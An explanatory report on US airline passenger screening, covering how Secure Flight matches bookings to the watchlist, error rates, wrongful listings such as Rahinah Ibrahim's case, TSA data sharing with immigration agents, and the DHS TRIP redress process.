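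By the time Noem acted, Gabbard was Director of National Intelligence and oversaw the National Counterterrorism Center. As with the No Fly List after 2006, the government dropped some screening after it had affected people who could complain publicly. Secure Flight and the watchlist continued as before.

### Passenger data and deportation

In October and November 2025 federal agents arrested several foreign citizens at airports as they set out on domestic flights. One was Any Lucia Lopez Belloza, a first-year student in Massachusetts who was flying to Texas to surprise her parents for Thanksgiving. The government deported her to Honduras two days later, despite a judge's order not to move her out of the state. The website Papers, Please!, which campaigns against identity checks on travellers, inferred from three such arrests that officials must be comparing airline reservations with immigration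 orders (*Has the TSA added immigration enforcement to “Secure Flight”?*).

The New York Times reported in December 2025 that immigration agents were using air passenger data for deportations. According to the newspaper, TSA sent Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) lists of travellers several times a week, and ICE compared them with its own records of people it could deport. A Department of Homeland Security spokeswoman defended the practice, saying that people in the country illegally should fly only to leave it. In January 2026 the news site FedScoop reported that a TSA official had clarified how the agency shares this data with ICE.

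The sharing therefore no longer seems to be in dispute. It is still uncertain whether Secure Flight now includes immigration orders, so that TSA's computers would withhold a boarding pass because of one. Papers, Please! suspects it does, because some of the travellers reportedly could not get boarding passes. That would be a larger change than sending a list to ICE, and three arrests are weak evidence for it.

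It is also unclear how the sharing fits TSA's own rules. An internal directive from 2025 said that Secure Flight data "shall not be shared for purposes of ordinary law enforcement". For people not on a watchlist, it allowed TSA to release data only in response to a written request linked to terrorism, transport security or national security, with case-by-case exceptions for emergencies such as a threat to life. Regularly giving lists to ICE seems inconsistent with these limits, so TSA has either changed the policy or interpreted it in a way the public has not seen.

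### Observers who lost Global Entry

Global Entry lets approved travellers pass through US border control faster and usually includes PreCheck. On July 24, 2026, three people who had watched or followed immigration agents sued the Department of Homeland Security, alleging that it had recorded them and then revoked their membership. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, is also a plaintiff. EPIC's *Complaint* (2026) alleges a secret "Protester Surveillance Policy".

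One plaintiff, Nicole Cleland of Minnesota, lost Global Entry three days after an encounter with a Border Patrol agent she had been following in her car, according to States Newsroom's *Suit alleges Homeland Security targeted people observing, protesting immigration agents* (2026). Another, a San Diego resident named Walker, was watching agents in a car park when, by her account, they boxed her in and pointed a camera at her face and number plate. She learned five days later that she had lost her membership, according to The Spokesman-Review's *DHS surveilled peaceful protesters and then yanked their Global Entry* (2026).

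The plaintiffs rely partly on the Privacy Act, which limits the records federal agencies can keep on how people exercise their First Amendment rights. EPIC's *Privacy Rights Advocates Challenge Trump-Vance Administration’s Secret Tracking of People* also lists claims of unlawful retaliation and arbitrary policymaking.

A spokesperson for Customs and Border Protection, which runs Global Entry, told States Newsroom that the agency does not revoke memberships "because someone exercises their First Amendment rights". The spokesperson said it revokes them for criminal activity, customs or immigration violations, and "inability to demonstrate low-risk traveler status", and added that people can ask for a review and can still travel without Global Entry. The department did not answer questions about its policy on recording observers or using facial recognition on them.

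Some other evidence suggests that agents were keeping records. The Intercept (2026), which sued in June to obtain documents on the subject, cites a video in which an agent tells a woman that "we have a nice little database" and that she is now considered a domestic terrorist. In another recording, an agent who has photographed an observer's number plate says the observer will have a hard time travelling. The agents may have been describing a real system or trying to frighten people, and neither remark shows that anyone was put on the terrorist watchlist.

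The timing of the revocations is suspicious, but people who lost their membership soon after meeting an agent are also the most likely to sue. It would help to know how many observers agents recorded and how many of those kept their membership. The government's explanation is also hard to test. A traveller accused of smuggling can answer the accusation, but Global Entry is an approval list, so a traveller who loses membership for "inability to demonstrate low-risk traveler status" must show that she is safe, perhaps without knowing what raised the doubt.

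## How does Secure Flight decide who may board?

A watchlist record affects a passenger at an airport only if someone matches the two. Secure Flight looks for matches among the bookings, and officers at the checkpoint must then check that each traveller is the person named in the booking.

### When each airline did its own matching

Airlines began checking passengers against government lists in the early 1990s. After 2001, TSA posted new copies of the No Fly and Selectee lists on a secure website, usually every day, and each airline compared its passengers with them in the 24 hours before a flight. A passenger counted as a match if the name and one other detail agreed with the list.

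TSA also expected airlines to look for similar names, but until April 2008 it did not tell them which variations to try. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2008) gives the example of a listed John Robert Smith who books as Robert Smith or J.R. Smith. A search for exact matches would miss either booking, and airlines did not yet have to collect full names. GAO interviewed 14 airlines, which had carried about 70 percent of domestic passengers in 2005. Some tried more variations than others, and not all looked for similar names. As a result, one airline could stop a passenger whom another let through.

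Airlines had a practical reason to search narrowly. Twelve of the 14 told GAO that many possible matches could cause queues at the ticket counter, where staff had to check each person's documents. But too narrow a search could miss someone on the No Fly List. From 2005 to 2007, TSA recorded several cases in which people on the list boarded international flights because an airline had failed to match them. Customs and Border Protection found most of these through its own second check, and some aircraft had to divert. Domestic flights had no second check, so nobody knows how often this happened on them.

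TSA's inspections did little to expose the problem. In fiscal year 2007, inspectors found airlines compliant in 99 percent of 1,145 inspections, but they recorded testing name matching in only 61. TSA found deficiencies when it specifically tested the matching of similar names in January 2008, and three months later it set a minimum standard that every airline had to meet.

### CAPPS II and the origin of Secure Flight

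Airlines also ran the Computer-Assisted Passenger Prescreening System (CAPPS), which picked passengers for extra searches by comparing each reservation and itinerary with a secret set of characteristics that TSA associated with terrorists.

In March 2003 TSA began work on a successor, CAPPS II, which would have used commercial databases as well as government ones. Government Executive's *Report renews questions about passenger-screening system* (2004) quotes a Homeland Security official describing a design that would first score confidence in a passenger's claimed identity and then score the passenger's risk. According to FindLaw's *A Death Knell for Airline Passenger Profiling*, people rated "unknown" would have had a closer search, while people rated "unacceptable" would have been refused a boarding pass and interviewed by police. So CAPPS II could in principle have stopped someone who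 was not on any list.

Congress had set eight conditions for CAPPS II, and GAO found that TSA had not adequately addressed seven of them by January 2004. In testimony that March, GAO added that an attacker who stole someone's identity might cancel out the system's security benefit. TSA dropped CAPPS II in August 2004 because of development problems and privacy concerns, and started Secure Flight soon afterwards. Secure Flight took over only the list matching, and airlines kept running the original CAPPS alongside it.

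The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act then provided the legal mandate in December. A spending law allowed only tests of Secure Flight until the Secretary of Homeland Security had certified that the program met ten conditions. These included conditions on redress, false matches, the accuracy of the search tools, protection against hackers, privacy and cost. TSA suspended the work in 2006 to rethink it, and published the final rule in October 2008.

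That September, the department certified that all ten conditions had been met. But GAO told congressional staff in January 2009 that TSA had generally not achieved five of them, including those on search tools and privacy. TSA still took over matching for its first flights on January 30, and GAO later wrote that TSA had done enough to justify starting initial operations. By April, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009), TSA had generally met nine conditions and had a plan for meeting the tenth, which covered cost and schedule.

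Campaigners at Papers, Please! thought GAO had been too lenient, as their title *GAO moves the goalposts to “approve” Secure Flight* suggests. The law also required TSA to show that the system could accurately predict which passengers might be a threat. GAO set this requirement aside because Secure Flight, unlike CAPPS II, makes no predictions. That reading is reasonable for a programme that only matches names, but officials still predict who might be a threat when they decide whom to list, and the certification did not cover those decisions.

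### From the booking to the boarding pass

Every passenger must give a full name, date of birth and gender. TSA first proposed making date of birth and gender optional, but required them in the final rule. The airline sends TSA these details, along with the itinerary and any passport details it has. The itinerary helps TSA decide which cases are most urgent and where to send police if needed. If a passenger changes their name, date of birth or flight in the last 72 hours before departure, the airline must send the details again.

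If TSA learns of a threat to a particular route, the rule lets it go beyond the usual lists and compare bookings on that route with the whole watchlist, or with other intelligence and police databases. A comparison takes milliseconds, according to TSA's *Keeping bad people off planes* (2024), and the programme screened over a billion passengers in the year to June 2024. Nearly all of them got an ordinary boarding pass.

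When a booking resembles a watchlist record closely enough, the airline has to withhold the boarding pass while a TSA analyst reviews the case. The analyst can search FBI, Defense Department and National Counterterrorism Center databases before asking the Threat Screening Center to confirm a match. If the analyst clears the passenger before she checks in, she never hears about the review.

Otherwise she can't check in online. At the airport, she shows her document to an agent or a suitable kiosk and waits while TSA checks again. If she is on the Selectee List, her boarding pass is marked, usually with the letters SSSS. If she is on the No Fly List, police may meet her. In fiscal year 2024, TSA confirmed 8,437 matches with watchlist records, 396 of them with the No Fly List.

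A Secure Flight manager quoted on the same page says the programme identified more known or suspected terrorists in its first few months than the airlines had in the years before, because it received better data. This is the agency's own account, but it fits what GAO had found about the airlines.

### How similar is similar enough?

The computers give each booking a score for how closely it resembles a watchlist record. TSA chooses how much each detail counts, which name variations and birth dates to accept, and the minimum score for a possible match. It keeps these settings secret, but an invented example shows how they work.

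Suppose the No Fly List includes Yusuf Qasimi, born on March 4, 1980. His name is Arabic, and people spell it several ways in English. A simple scoring rule starts at 100 and subtracts 5 points for each letter that must be added, removed or changed to turn the name on the booking into the name on the list.

| Name on the booking | Letters to change | Score | Who is travelling | Strict threshold (95) | Loose threshold (85) |
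|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yusuf Qasimi | 0 | 100 | The listed man | Stopped | Stopped |
| Yousuf Qasimi | 1 | 95 | The listed man | Stopped | Stopped |
| Youssef Qasimi | 3 | 85 | The listed man | Missed | Stopped |
| Youssef Kassimi | 5 | 75 | The listed man | Missed | Missed |
| Yusuf Qasim | 1 | 95 | Someone else | Stopped | Stopped |
| Yunus Qasimi | 2 | 90 | Someone else | Cleared | Stopped |
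| Yusuf Hashimi | 2 | 90 | Someone else | Cleared | Stopped |

With the strict threshold, Qasimi can get through by spelling his first name Youssef. The loose threshold catches that spelling, but also stops Yunus Qasimi and Yusuf Hashimi, who have nothing to do with him. Catching "Youssef Kassimi" as well would require lowering the threshold to 75, which would stop many more strangers.

No threshold gets every row right, because two of the suspect's own spellings score lower than the names of the three other men. Better software would help, for instance by treating K and Q as equivalent, since both often stand for the same Arabic letter. But it could not tell the suspect by name from a stranger who really is called Yusuf Qasimi.

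Date of birth can tell those two men apart. Suppose the loose threshold flags 200 innocent passengers over a year, with birthdays spread evenly across 50 years. That is about 18,000 possible dates, so there is about a 1 percent chance that any of the 200 shares the suspect's date of birth. If TSA accepts any date within a year of his, about eight of them remain. Checking date of birth removes most of the false matches in both cases, so TSA can allow more variation in spelling.

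This only works if the date in the record is right. If a clerk swapped the day and month, Qasimi's record would give his birthday as April 3 instead of March 4. A system that requires the exact date would then clear him even if he booked under the listed spelling, but one that allows a year either side would still stop him. Allowing a wider range of dates therefore involves the same trade-off as allowing more spellings of the name.

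Before launching Secure Flight, TSA had to decide how wide a range of birth dates to accept as a match. To test the system, a contractor made up a watchlist and about 12,000 passenger records, nearly 1,500 of which were plausible variations on the watchlist entries. Secure Flight missed some of these, mainly because the contractor accepted a wider range of birth dates than TSA did, according to GAO. The number missed is secret. TSA's intelligence officials concluded that the missed records did not pose an unacceptable risk, and that a wider range would produce too many false matches.

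The officials who dismissed the misses may have been right, since analysts can review only so many possible matches a day. But they came from the same office whose policy had produced the misses, and the contractor had chosen its range after studying part of the real watchlist. GAO did not assess whether TSA's definition of a match was good, but it recommended regularly measuring both kinds of error. In 2014, GAO found that TSA still lacked timely and reliable data on missed matches. TSA has since set up a way to record them.

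### Is the traveller the person on the ticket?

Secure Flight checks the details the passenger typed into the booking, which may be false. At the checkpoint, an officer or a machine therefore compares the traveller with an identity document, and the document with the travel details. Passengers with PreCheck or Touchless ID can now complete these checks at self-service gates at three major airports, as ABC News' *New self-service TSA ID checks at some airports could help save time* (2026) reports.

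The comparison has to use the booking itself rather than a printed boarding pass. Otherwise Qasimi could buy a ticket under an invented name, alter the printed pass to show his real name, and present his real driving licence. The pass and licence would match, even though nobody had looked up the name Qasimi. The 2008 rule provided for bar codes on boarding passes to prevent this forgery.

The United States has no national identity card, so most domestic travellers show a state driving licence. A REAL ID is a licence that meets federal standards, and getting one usually means showing the state more documents. The requirement to show a REAL ID or another acceptable document was due to start in 2008, but the government repeatedly postponed it, according to WHYY's *U.S. air travelers without REAL IDs will be charged a $45 fee*. TSA began enforcing it on May 7, 2025. By that December, about 94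 percent of travellers were complying (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

Other acceptable documents include passports, military and tribal cards, and Global Entry cards. Money Talks News' *Flying for the Holidays Without a REAL ID Costs $45* (2026) notes that PreCheck membership cannot serve as identification because it does not come with a card. PreCheck shows that the government has vetted someone of that name, but not that the traveller is that person. TSA accepts a REAL ID for up to two years after it expires, although a passenger delayed as a possible match needs an unexpired document.

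Since February 1, 2026, adults without an acceptable document have had to use a service called ConfirmID. TSA proposed an $18 fee and raised it to $45 less than two weeks later, according to AAAE (2025), an association of airport executives. The traveller enters his legal name and travel date online, pays, and takes the receipt to the checkpoint with whatever government identification he has. TSA then tries to confirm his identity by checking passport records and asking questions he should be able to answer. This takes 10 to 30 minutes, according to AirlineGeeks' *TSA Sets $45 Fee for Non-REAL ID Travelers*. The payment covers ten days of travel, and TSA keeps the money even if it cannot confirm the traveller's identity and turns him away.

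ConfirmID helps travelers who have lost their wallets. It could also be a weak point, because a thief with enough of another person's records might answer the questions as well as that person would. The risk depends on the questions and on what else TSA checks.

Suppose Qasimi travels with a stolen licence belonging to Peter Novak, who looks like him and is not on any list. Secure Flight compares Novak's name and date of birth with the watchlist, finds no match and clears the booking. That result is correct for Novak, but Secure Flight has not checked Qasimi, and no choice of threshold would change that. Only the checkpoint can stop him, if someone notices that his face doesn't match the photo or that something is wrong with the licence.

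Matching names is still of some use, although Papers, Please! argues that it is useless because dangerous passengers are the ones most likely to travel under someone else's name. Some suspects do not know that they are on a list, and one who does know has to find a convincing document, which costs money and may bring him to the attention of the police. The 8,437 confirmed matches show that many listed people fly under details close enough to their own for TSA to recognise them. But these people are probably not a fair sample of those on the list, because someone planning an attack has more reason to hide his name than someone who is not. A man using Novak's licence would still go through the ordinary search for weapons, but he would avoid the closer search or refusal of boarding that his own name would have brought.

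## How often is the system wrong?

TSA has published the number of passengers it correctly matched to the watchlist in a year, but not the number it matched by mistake. Most of what outsiders know about the errors comes from audits, many of them old, and from a few cases that reached the newspapers or the courts.

### Mistaken for someone on the list

In March 2004 airline staff repeatedly refused to give Senator Edward "Ted" Kennedy a boarding pass because someone on the list had used the alias "T. Kennedy". Supervisors let him fly each time, but his office needed more than three weeks and the help of the Secretary of Homeland Security to stop the refusals. Kennedy described them at a Senate hearing that August. In 2023 a Senate committee still counted the case among the system's prominent mistakes, according to The Washington Times.

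Nobody counted how many less famous travellers had the same trouble. Between December 2003 and January 2006, agencies sent the Terrorist Screening Center tens of thousands of possible matches, and about half turned out to be the wrong person, according to GAO's *Terrorist Watch List Screening* (2006). More than half of all the names the computers flagged must have been false matches, because agencies and airlines had already thrown out the obvious mistakes, for instance by comparing birth dates. They had no ready figures on how many they threw out.

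GAO thought misidentified people were probably a small fraction of everyone screened. That is likely, but domestic flights alone carried 658 million passengers in a year, so even one in a thousand would be 658,000 passengers. People who wrote to complain described missed flights, extra travel costs, and officers who would not let them call their families. At the border, the extra inspection could take several hours. In December 2004 and again in May 2005, an international flight had to divert because a passenger seemed to be on the No Fly List. Both times, investigators found that the passenger was not the person on the list.

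Secure Flight replaced the airlines' varying methods with one set of rules that also compares dates of birth. A 72-year-old senator would now be hard to confuse with a much younger suspect who used a similar name.

Judging by complaints, false matches seem to have become rarer. In 2005 the screening agencies handled thousands of complaints, most of them from misidentified people. In its 2025 report, GAO found only 21 such cases among the complaints that US persons made from December 2021 to September 2023. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because the later one leaves out foreigners, but the difference is so large that better matching probably explains much of it.

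### What share of matches are right?

Even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms when the people it looks for are very rare. TSA screened over a billion passengers in the year to June 2024, and confirmed 396 matches with the No Fly List in fiscal year 2024. TSA does not publish how often its computers wrongly match passengers to that list, but suppose they did so for 1 passenger in every 100,000. About 10,000 matches would be wrong and 396 would be right, so only about 4 percent of the matches would be right.

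The general formula is:

**share of matches that are right = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)**

Here *b* is the base rate, the share of passengers who really are on the list. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of those people whom the system matches, and the false-match rate, *f*, is the share of everyone else whom it matches by mistake. Outsiders do not know *b* or *d*, but TSA's figures put their product at 396 in a billion, or about 0.0000004. If *f* is 0.00001, the share of matches that are correct is about 0.04.

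The result depends heavily on the assumed rate:

| Assumed false-match rate | False matches per billion passengers | Share of No Fly matches that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 4% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 28% |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 80% |

For half of the matches to be right, the computers could make only one mistake in about 2.5 million passengers.

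The base rate, meaning the share of passengers who are actually listed, matters just as much. TSA confirmed 8,437 matches with the watchlist records it uses, including the 396. If the computers wrongly matched 1 passenger in 100,000 to any of those records, about 46 percent of the matches would be right, because there are more listed people to find. In practice, a longer list also has more names that resemble other passengers' names, so the false-match rate would rise too.

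These percentages are for the computers' first alerts. TSA's analysts then clear many of these, so we can't conclude that 10,000 innocent people a year miss their flights.

TSA also counts journeys rather than people. Someone who flies 40 times a year and shares a name and birth year with a suspect could produce 40 false matches, and 250 such people would produce all 10,000. The 396 confirmed matches may also involve fewer than 396 people. The passenger total and the match totals may cover slightly different twelve-month periods, but this hardly affects the result.

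TSA's other published figure does little to narrow the range. If the agency still clears more than 99 percent of passengers before they reach the airport, as it said in 2013, the number not cleared in advance could be anything up to 10 million a year. That would include people delayed by incomplete bookings as well as those who resemble someone on a list.

### Errors in the records

Some of the 396 confirmed matches may be people who should not be on the No Fly List at all.

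The Justice Department's inspector general looked for such errors in audits between 2005 and 2009. The June 2005 audit, as GAO summarised it, found duplicate records, records with missing information, and records whose source was unclear. In the 2007 audit, inspectors tested 105 records that Terrorist Screening Center staff had already checked for quality and found that 38 percent still contained mistakes.

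The 2009 audit found about 24,000 outdated FBI listings. In 8 percent of the closed investigations the inspectors reviewed, the FBI had never removed the person from the watchlist. It had also failed to nominate the suspect for the watchlist in about 15 percent of a sample of 216 terrorism investigations.

These percentages don't measure how many listed people were innocent. A record with a misspelled street name counts as inaccurate even if the person is a terrorist, and someone whose FBI case has closed may still belong on the list because of another agency's evidence. The audits are also at least 17 years old, and the agencies have changed their procedures since then. Still, when independent inspectors were able to examine the files, they found that errors were common.

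Complaints provide some more recent evidence. In 2005 the center handled 112 complaints passed on by screening agencies, and took 31 mistakenly listed people off the watchlist. Between December 2021 and September 2023, about a third of the listed US persons who complained came off it, according to GAO. But people who complain are more likely than others to have a good case, so the error rate for the whole list is probably lower than a third. Some of the people removed may also have been listed correctly at first, and come off because their circumstances had changed.

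### Rahinah Ibrahim's case

The best-documented wrongful listing began with a form that Kevin Kelley, an FBI agent in San Jose, California, filled in in November 2004. He wanted to put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian mother of four who was finishing a doctorate in construction engineering at Stanford University, on several lists. The form named six databases, and he was supposed to tick the ones she should *not* be entered into.

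Kelley ticked the boxes for the four lists he wanted her on, including the Selectee List and the State Department's visa lookout system. He left two boxes blank, which put her on the No Fly List and a border inspection list instead. The fullest account of what followed is *Ibrahim v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2019), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

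Kelley interviewed Ibrahim that December and asked her about Jemaah Islamiyah, a terrorist organisation she knew only from the news. She belonged to Jemaah Islah Malaysia, a professional association for Malaysians who had studied abroad. The trial judge declined to find that Kelley had confused the two groups.

On January 2, 2005, Ibrahim went to San Francisco airport with her 14-year-old daughter to fly to a conference in Hawaii. She was recovering from surgery and needed a wheelchair. Airline staff found her name on the No Fly List and called the police, who handcuffed her and held her in a cell for about two hours. Nobody told her why. An official then said that she was no longer on the list, and she flew the next day after extra screening.

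In March, she tried to return to Stanford from Malaysia, but airline staff would not let her board. The State Department had revoked her student visa in January. One visa official had written that the revocations in her batch contained "virtually no derogatory information", but that the department would treat the opening of an FBI investigation as sufficient grounds. Another explained the practice in an email: "The idea is to revoke first and resolve the issues later". He guessed that she could probably get a new visa, but she never did.

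Correcting the form would not have solved all of this. If Kelley had ticked the right boxes, Ibrahim would still have been on the Selectee List and the visa lookout system, and the court record does not show why the FBI suspected her in the first place. At the time, agencies had no common standard for nominations. In February 2006 a government agent asked for her removal from every watchlist because the case had closed and she had "no nexus to terrorism". That request took seven months to produce a result:

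| Date | What happened to Ibrahim's watchlist record |
|---|---|
| November 2004 | Kelley puts her on the No Fly List by mistake |
| September 2006 | The government removes her from the watchlist because she does not meet the reasonable-suspicion standard |
| March 2007 | It lists her again, for reasons the record does not explain |
| May 2007 | It removes her again |
| October 2009 | It lists her a third time, under a secret exception to the standard |

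*Source: Ninth Circuit.*

Ibrahim did not learn any of this through the official complaints procedure either. She complained to TSA in March 2005. TSA replied almost a year later, after she had sued, and said only that it had corrected any records that needed correcting. When she applied for a visa in 2009 to attend hearings in her case, a consular officer refused it and wrote "(Terrorist)" on the form.

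The government fought the lawsuit for eight years. It twice persuaded the trial court to dismiss Ibrahim's claims against federal agencies, and the appeals court twice revived at least some of them. In the second appeal, decided in 2012, the government argued that a foreigner who had left the country could not bring such a case. The judges held that Ibrahim could, because her years at Stanford and her continuing work with American colleagues gave her a substantial connection to the United States. Many foreigners on the list would have no such connection.

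In May 2013 the government admitted that it had put her on the No Fly List by mistake. Her lawyers questioned Kelley under oath that September, and he learned only then that he had filled in the form incorrectly.

The trial, the first over the No Fly List, lasted five days in December 2013. Neither side used classified information, but the judge still had to ask the public to leave at least ten times because the government said some evidence was too sensitive. Ibrahim could not get a visa to attend. Her daughter, a US citizen and a possible witness, could not board her flight to the trial because of another watchlist mistake, which the government quickly corrected.

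Government lawyers conceded at trial that Ibrahim was not and never had been a threat to national security. Judge William Alsup ruled in *Ibrahim v. Dept. of Homeland Sec* (2014) that the government had denied her procedural due process. He called Kelley's mistake "no minor human error but an error with palpable impact", as quoted in The Nation's *After an FBI Agent Checked the Wrong Box, a Woman Was Barred*.

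Alsup ordered the government to correct every record that contained the 2004 mistake, to tell Ibrahim that she was no longer on the No Fly List, and to tell her which part of immigration law had made her ineligible for the visas. He did not order it to admit her to the country. When the appeals court ruled in 2019, she was still on the watchlist under the secret exception and had not been able to return.

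That later ruling was about legal fees. Ibrahim's lawyers had worked without pay. The law makes the government cover a winning opponent's legal fees unless its position was "substantially justified", and they asked for $3.6 million in fees and $294,000 in expenses. Alsup awarded about $420,000 in fees and $35,000 in expenses, partly because he thought the government had been justified at some stages of the case. The Ninth Circuit set the award aside and told him to recalculate it. It held that a court must judge the government's position as a whole, and that the position behind this lawsuit "was not justified at all, much less substantially".

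One case cannot show how often such mistakes happen. But uncovering this mistake took eight years of litigation and millions of dollars of legal work, and even the agent who made it did not know about it. Someone with the same problem and no lawyer would probably never have found out, so the small number of proven cases is weak evidence that wrongful listings are rare.

### The attempted bombings of 2009 and 2010

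Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, boarded a flight from Amsterdam to Detroit on December 25, 2009, with explosives in his underwear. The device failed to explode properly, and passengers and crew overpowered him.

His father's warning to the US embassy that November concerned extremists in Yemen. Embassy staff passed it on, but they misspelled the son's name when they checked for a visa and missed that he had a valid one. The government also had his entry in the classified database and intelligence that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was preparing a Nigerian for an attack. Nobody put these pieces together and nominated him to the watchlist. A Senate committee later concluded that the government had enough information to list him, The Washington Times reported.

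The fault was therefore in nomination. Abdulmutallab travelled under his own name, but the watchlist had no record of him, so even a perfect matching system would have cleared him.

Officials quickly put the right person, Faisal Shahzad, on the No Fly List, but the airline was using an old copy. Shahzad left a car bomb in Times Square, New York, on May 1, 2010. It failed to go off, and investigators identified him within two days. Officials added him to the list around midday on May 3. That evening he bought a ticket to Dubai on his way to the airport, paid in cash and boarded the plane.

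Emirates was still doing its own matching and had not checked the latest update. Customs and Border Protection spotted Shahzad's name on the final passenger list, and officers arrested him on board before take-off. TSA then cut the time airlines had to check their passengers after an urgent addition to the list from 24 hours to two. Once Secure Flight took over the matching, TSA could check bookings against an up-to-date list itself.

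Shahzad was trying to escape, not attack the plane, and no list of air passengers could have kept his car out of Times Square. His case counts both for and against the system. The airline missed him, but the second check caught him because he was on the no-fly list.

Border officers, like airlines, missed some listed people. In October 2007 GAO reported that officers had admitted some people to the country before agencies discovered they were on the watchlist. Comparing old passenger lists with the watchlist can uncover such misses, but it can't identify a listed person who flew under a stolen identity.

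### Have the lists prevented attacks?

Officials are confident that the system works. One TSA manager called Secure Flight "outrageously successful", noting that it handles about 3.4 million passengers a day without disrupting the airlines' business. Running that smoothly is a real achievement, but it doesn't show how many attacks the programme stops.

The 8,437 confirmed matches do not settle the question either, because TSA has not said what happened to those people. Some older evidence covers the watchlist as a whole. From December 2003 to May 2007, agencies confirmed about 53,000 encounters with listed people, in airports and elsewhere, and most often questioned them and let them go. Some of these conversations may have produced useful intelligence, but most of the people were probably not on their way to commit an attack, since officers released them.

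The September 11 attacks are a better argument for having a list. Two of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, were on the State Department list that the aviation agency never received, and both bought their tickets in their own names. With that list, airline staff could have stopped two of the five men who hijacked American Airlines Flight 77, though nobody can know whether the other three would have gone ahead.

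However, a terrorist group that knows about the list can adapt by sending someone whom no government suspects, or by attacking a target that has no identity check. Having to adapt makes planning harder, which is a benefit, but some of the attacks kept off aircraft may happen elsewhere.

The government judged Quiet Skies by the number of attacks it stopped. It has apparently never published an estimate of that number for the No Fly List, so the public cannot judge the list the same way.

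Such an evaluation would be difficult, mainly because deterred attackers do not appear in the records. In the same years, airports and airlines also strengthened cockpit doors and improved explosives screening, and passengers became more willing to fight back. Each of these changes could explain part of any fall in attacks.

Attacks are also too rare for a simple before-and-after comparison to show whether the list works. Suppose that without the list, terrorists would attack a US flight at random times, once every five years on average. Even if the list did nothing, there would be about a 14 percent chance of a decade without an attack, which its supporters could easily take as proof that it worked.

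Researchers with access to the files could learn more by checking what investigators later found out about everyone refused boarding in a given year, and counting how many had been planning violence. This would miss people whom the list deterred from booking, but would at least show whether those it stopped were dangerous.

### Rates that outsiders cannot calculate

Publishing some of the missing figures would probably carry little risk. TSA must know roughly how often its analysts clear a passenger the computers have flagged, and an attacker could not use a yearly total to work out who is on the list or how the matching works. With that number, anyone could replace the assumed rate in the calculation above with a real one.

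The case for keeping the rate of missed matches secret is stronger. If TSA announced that its computers missed 5 percent of altered spellings, a suspect would learn that altering his name was worth trying. TSA could still give the figure to GAO or to congressional committees, which regularly handle secret information.

To estimate the share of wrongful listings, independent reviewers would have to draw a random sample of records and read the evidence behind each one. The inspector general's 2009 work shows that this is possible for FBI cases. GAO examined the treatment of US persons more recently, but its public report omits even the number of them on the watchlist because agencies considered it sensitive.

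The government cannot know the full rate of missed threats because it cannot count dangerous people whom no agency has noticed. It learns about some of them when they attack, as it did with Abdulmutallab, but those who travel without attacking remain unknown.

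## What can a traveller who is wrongly stopped do?

A traveller of any nationality who has had trouble with screening at an airport or border can complain to DHS TRIP. This is a good way to deal with a false match. It sometimes gets a wrongly listed person off the watchlist, but most applicants never learn whether they were on it.

Congress requires the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to provide a "timely and fair process" for people it has wrongly identified as a threat, and the department opened DHS TRIP for this purpose in February 2007. DHS now expects about 26,000 applications a year, according to its *Information Collection Supporting Statement*. TSA runs the programme with ten full-time staff, which works out to about ten new applications per person each working day, although officials in other agencies do much of the reviewing.

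### From application to reply

Yunus Qasimi, the invented passenger whose name resembles that of a man on the No Fly List, would start with an online form. He would give his full name and date of birth, describe what happened, and send a copy of his passport or another unexpired document with a photograph. TSA used to estimate that this took an hour, but lowered its estimate to half an hour after five people tried the form.

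A traveller gets a seven-digit redress number as soon as he applies for redress. Virgin Australia's *Redress Number information* warns passengers that the government still has to process the application, so having a number does not mean the government has cleared them. Until then, the number is mainly useful for checking the progress of his case online.

TSA's staff then sort the applications. Complaints about visas or border inspections may need an answer from the State Department or Customs and Border Protection. If an application seems to involve the terrorist watchlist, it goes to the redress office of the Threat Screening Center (TSC), which checks whether the applicant is the person in the record.

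If the traveller is on the watchlist, the TSC's redress office asks the agency that nominated him whether its information is still valid, going through the National Counterterrorism Center in international cases. The TSC can then keep, change or remove the record.

DHS TRIP may tell the traveller by letter that the government has made any necessary changes to his records, but it usually doesn't tell him whether he was on the watchlist. Rahinah Ibrahim got much the same answer from TSA in 2006. An applicant who receives this letter may have been removed from the watchlist, still be on it, or never have been on it. He may have to book another flight to find out whether anything has changed.

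### What a redress number can fix

The redress number lets Secure Flight match a traveller to the result of his case, as American Airlines' *Travel Redress Inquiry Program (TRIP) and Canadian Travel Number* explains. If DHS TRIP finds that TSA confused Yunus with the listed man, TSA adds Yunus to its Cleared List. When he next books a flight and enters his number, Secure Flight can identify him as someone TSA has already cleared.

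GAO found that travellers on the Cleared List should have no more delays from this kind of confusion if they use the number correctly. If Yunus forgets to enter it, TSA may stop him again, because his name is still very close to the listed one. Customs and Border Protection creates an override record once the TSC has told it about the mistake, so that officers do not pull the same traveller aside at the border.

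None of this helps Daniel, the American in the earlier example who is on the watchlist because of two meetings, a $400 payment and a question in a forum. He can get a redress number as easily as Yunus can, but TSA has not confused him with anyone, so the number only makes it easier to confirm that he is the man in the record.

Daniel's application could still help him, because it makes officials look at his record again. If the FBI has since concluded that the $400 was rent, the TSC can remove him, and he would then fly normally with or without a number. Someone in his position therefore depends on the agencies that listed him to change the record.

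### What happened to 20,000 complaints

US persons made roughly 20,000 inquiries to DHS TRIP between December 7, 2021 and September 30, 2023. According to GAO, only 289 of them, or 1.5 percent, came from people who were on the watchlist or whom officials had mistaken for someone on it. The vast majority had other causes, such as random selection for a search, which correcting records cannot prevent.

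Only some of the 289 applicants reported trouble boarding. Others complained about extra searches before a flight, inspections at customs or being refused Global Entry.

| Result | Inquiries | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|
| On the watchlist, no change | 171 | 59% |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 | 31% |
| Not on the watchlist, but mistaken for someone who was | 21 | 7% |
| Moved to a subset with milder effects | 9 | 3% |

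*Source: GAO.*

Besides the 21 cases of mistaken identity, 268 inquiries came from people who were on the watchlist. The government removed or downgraded the person in 97 of those cases (36 percent).

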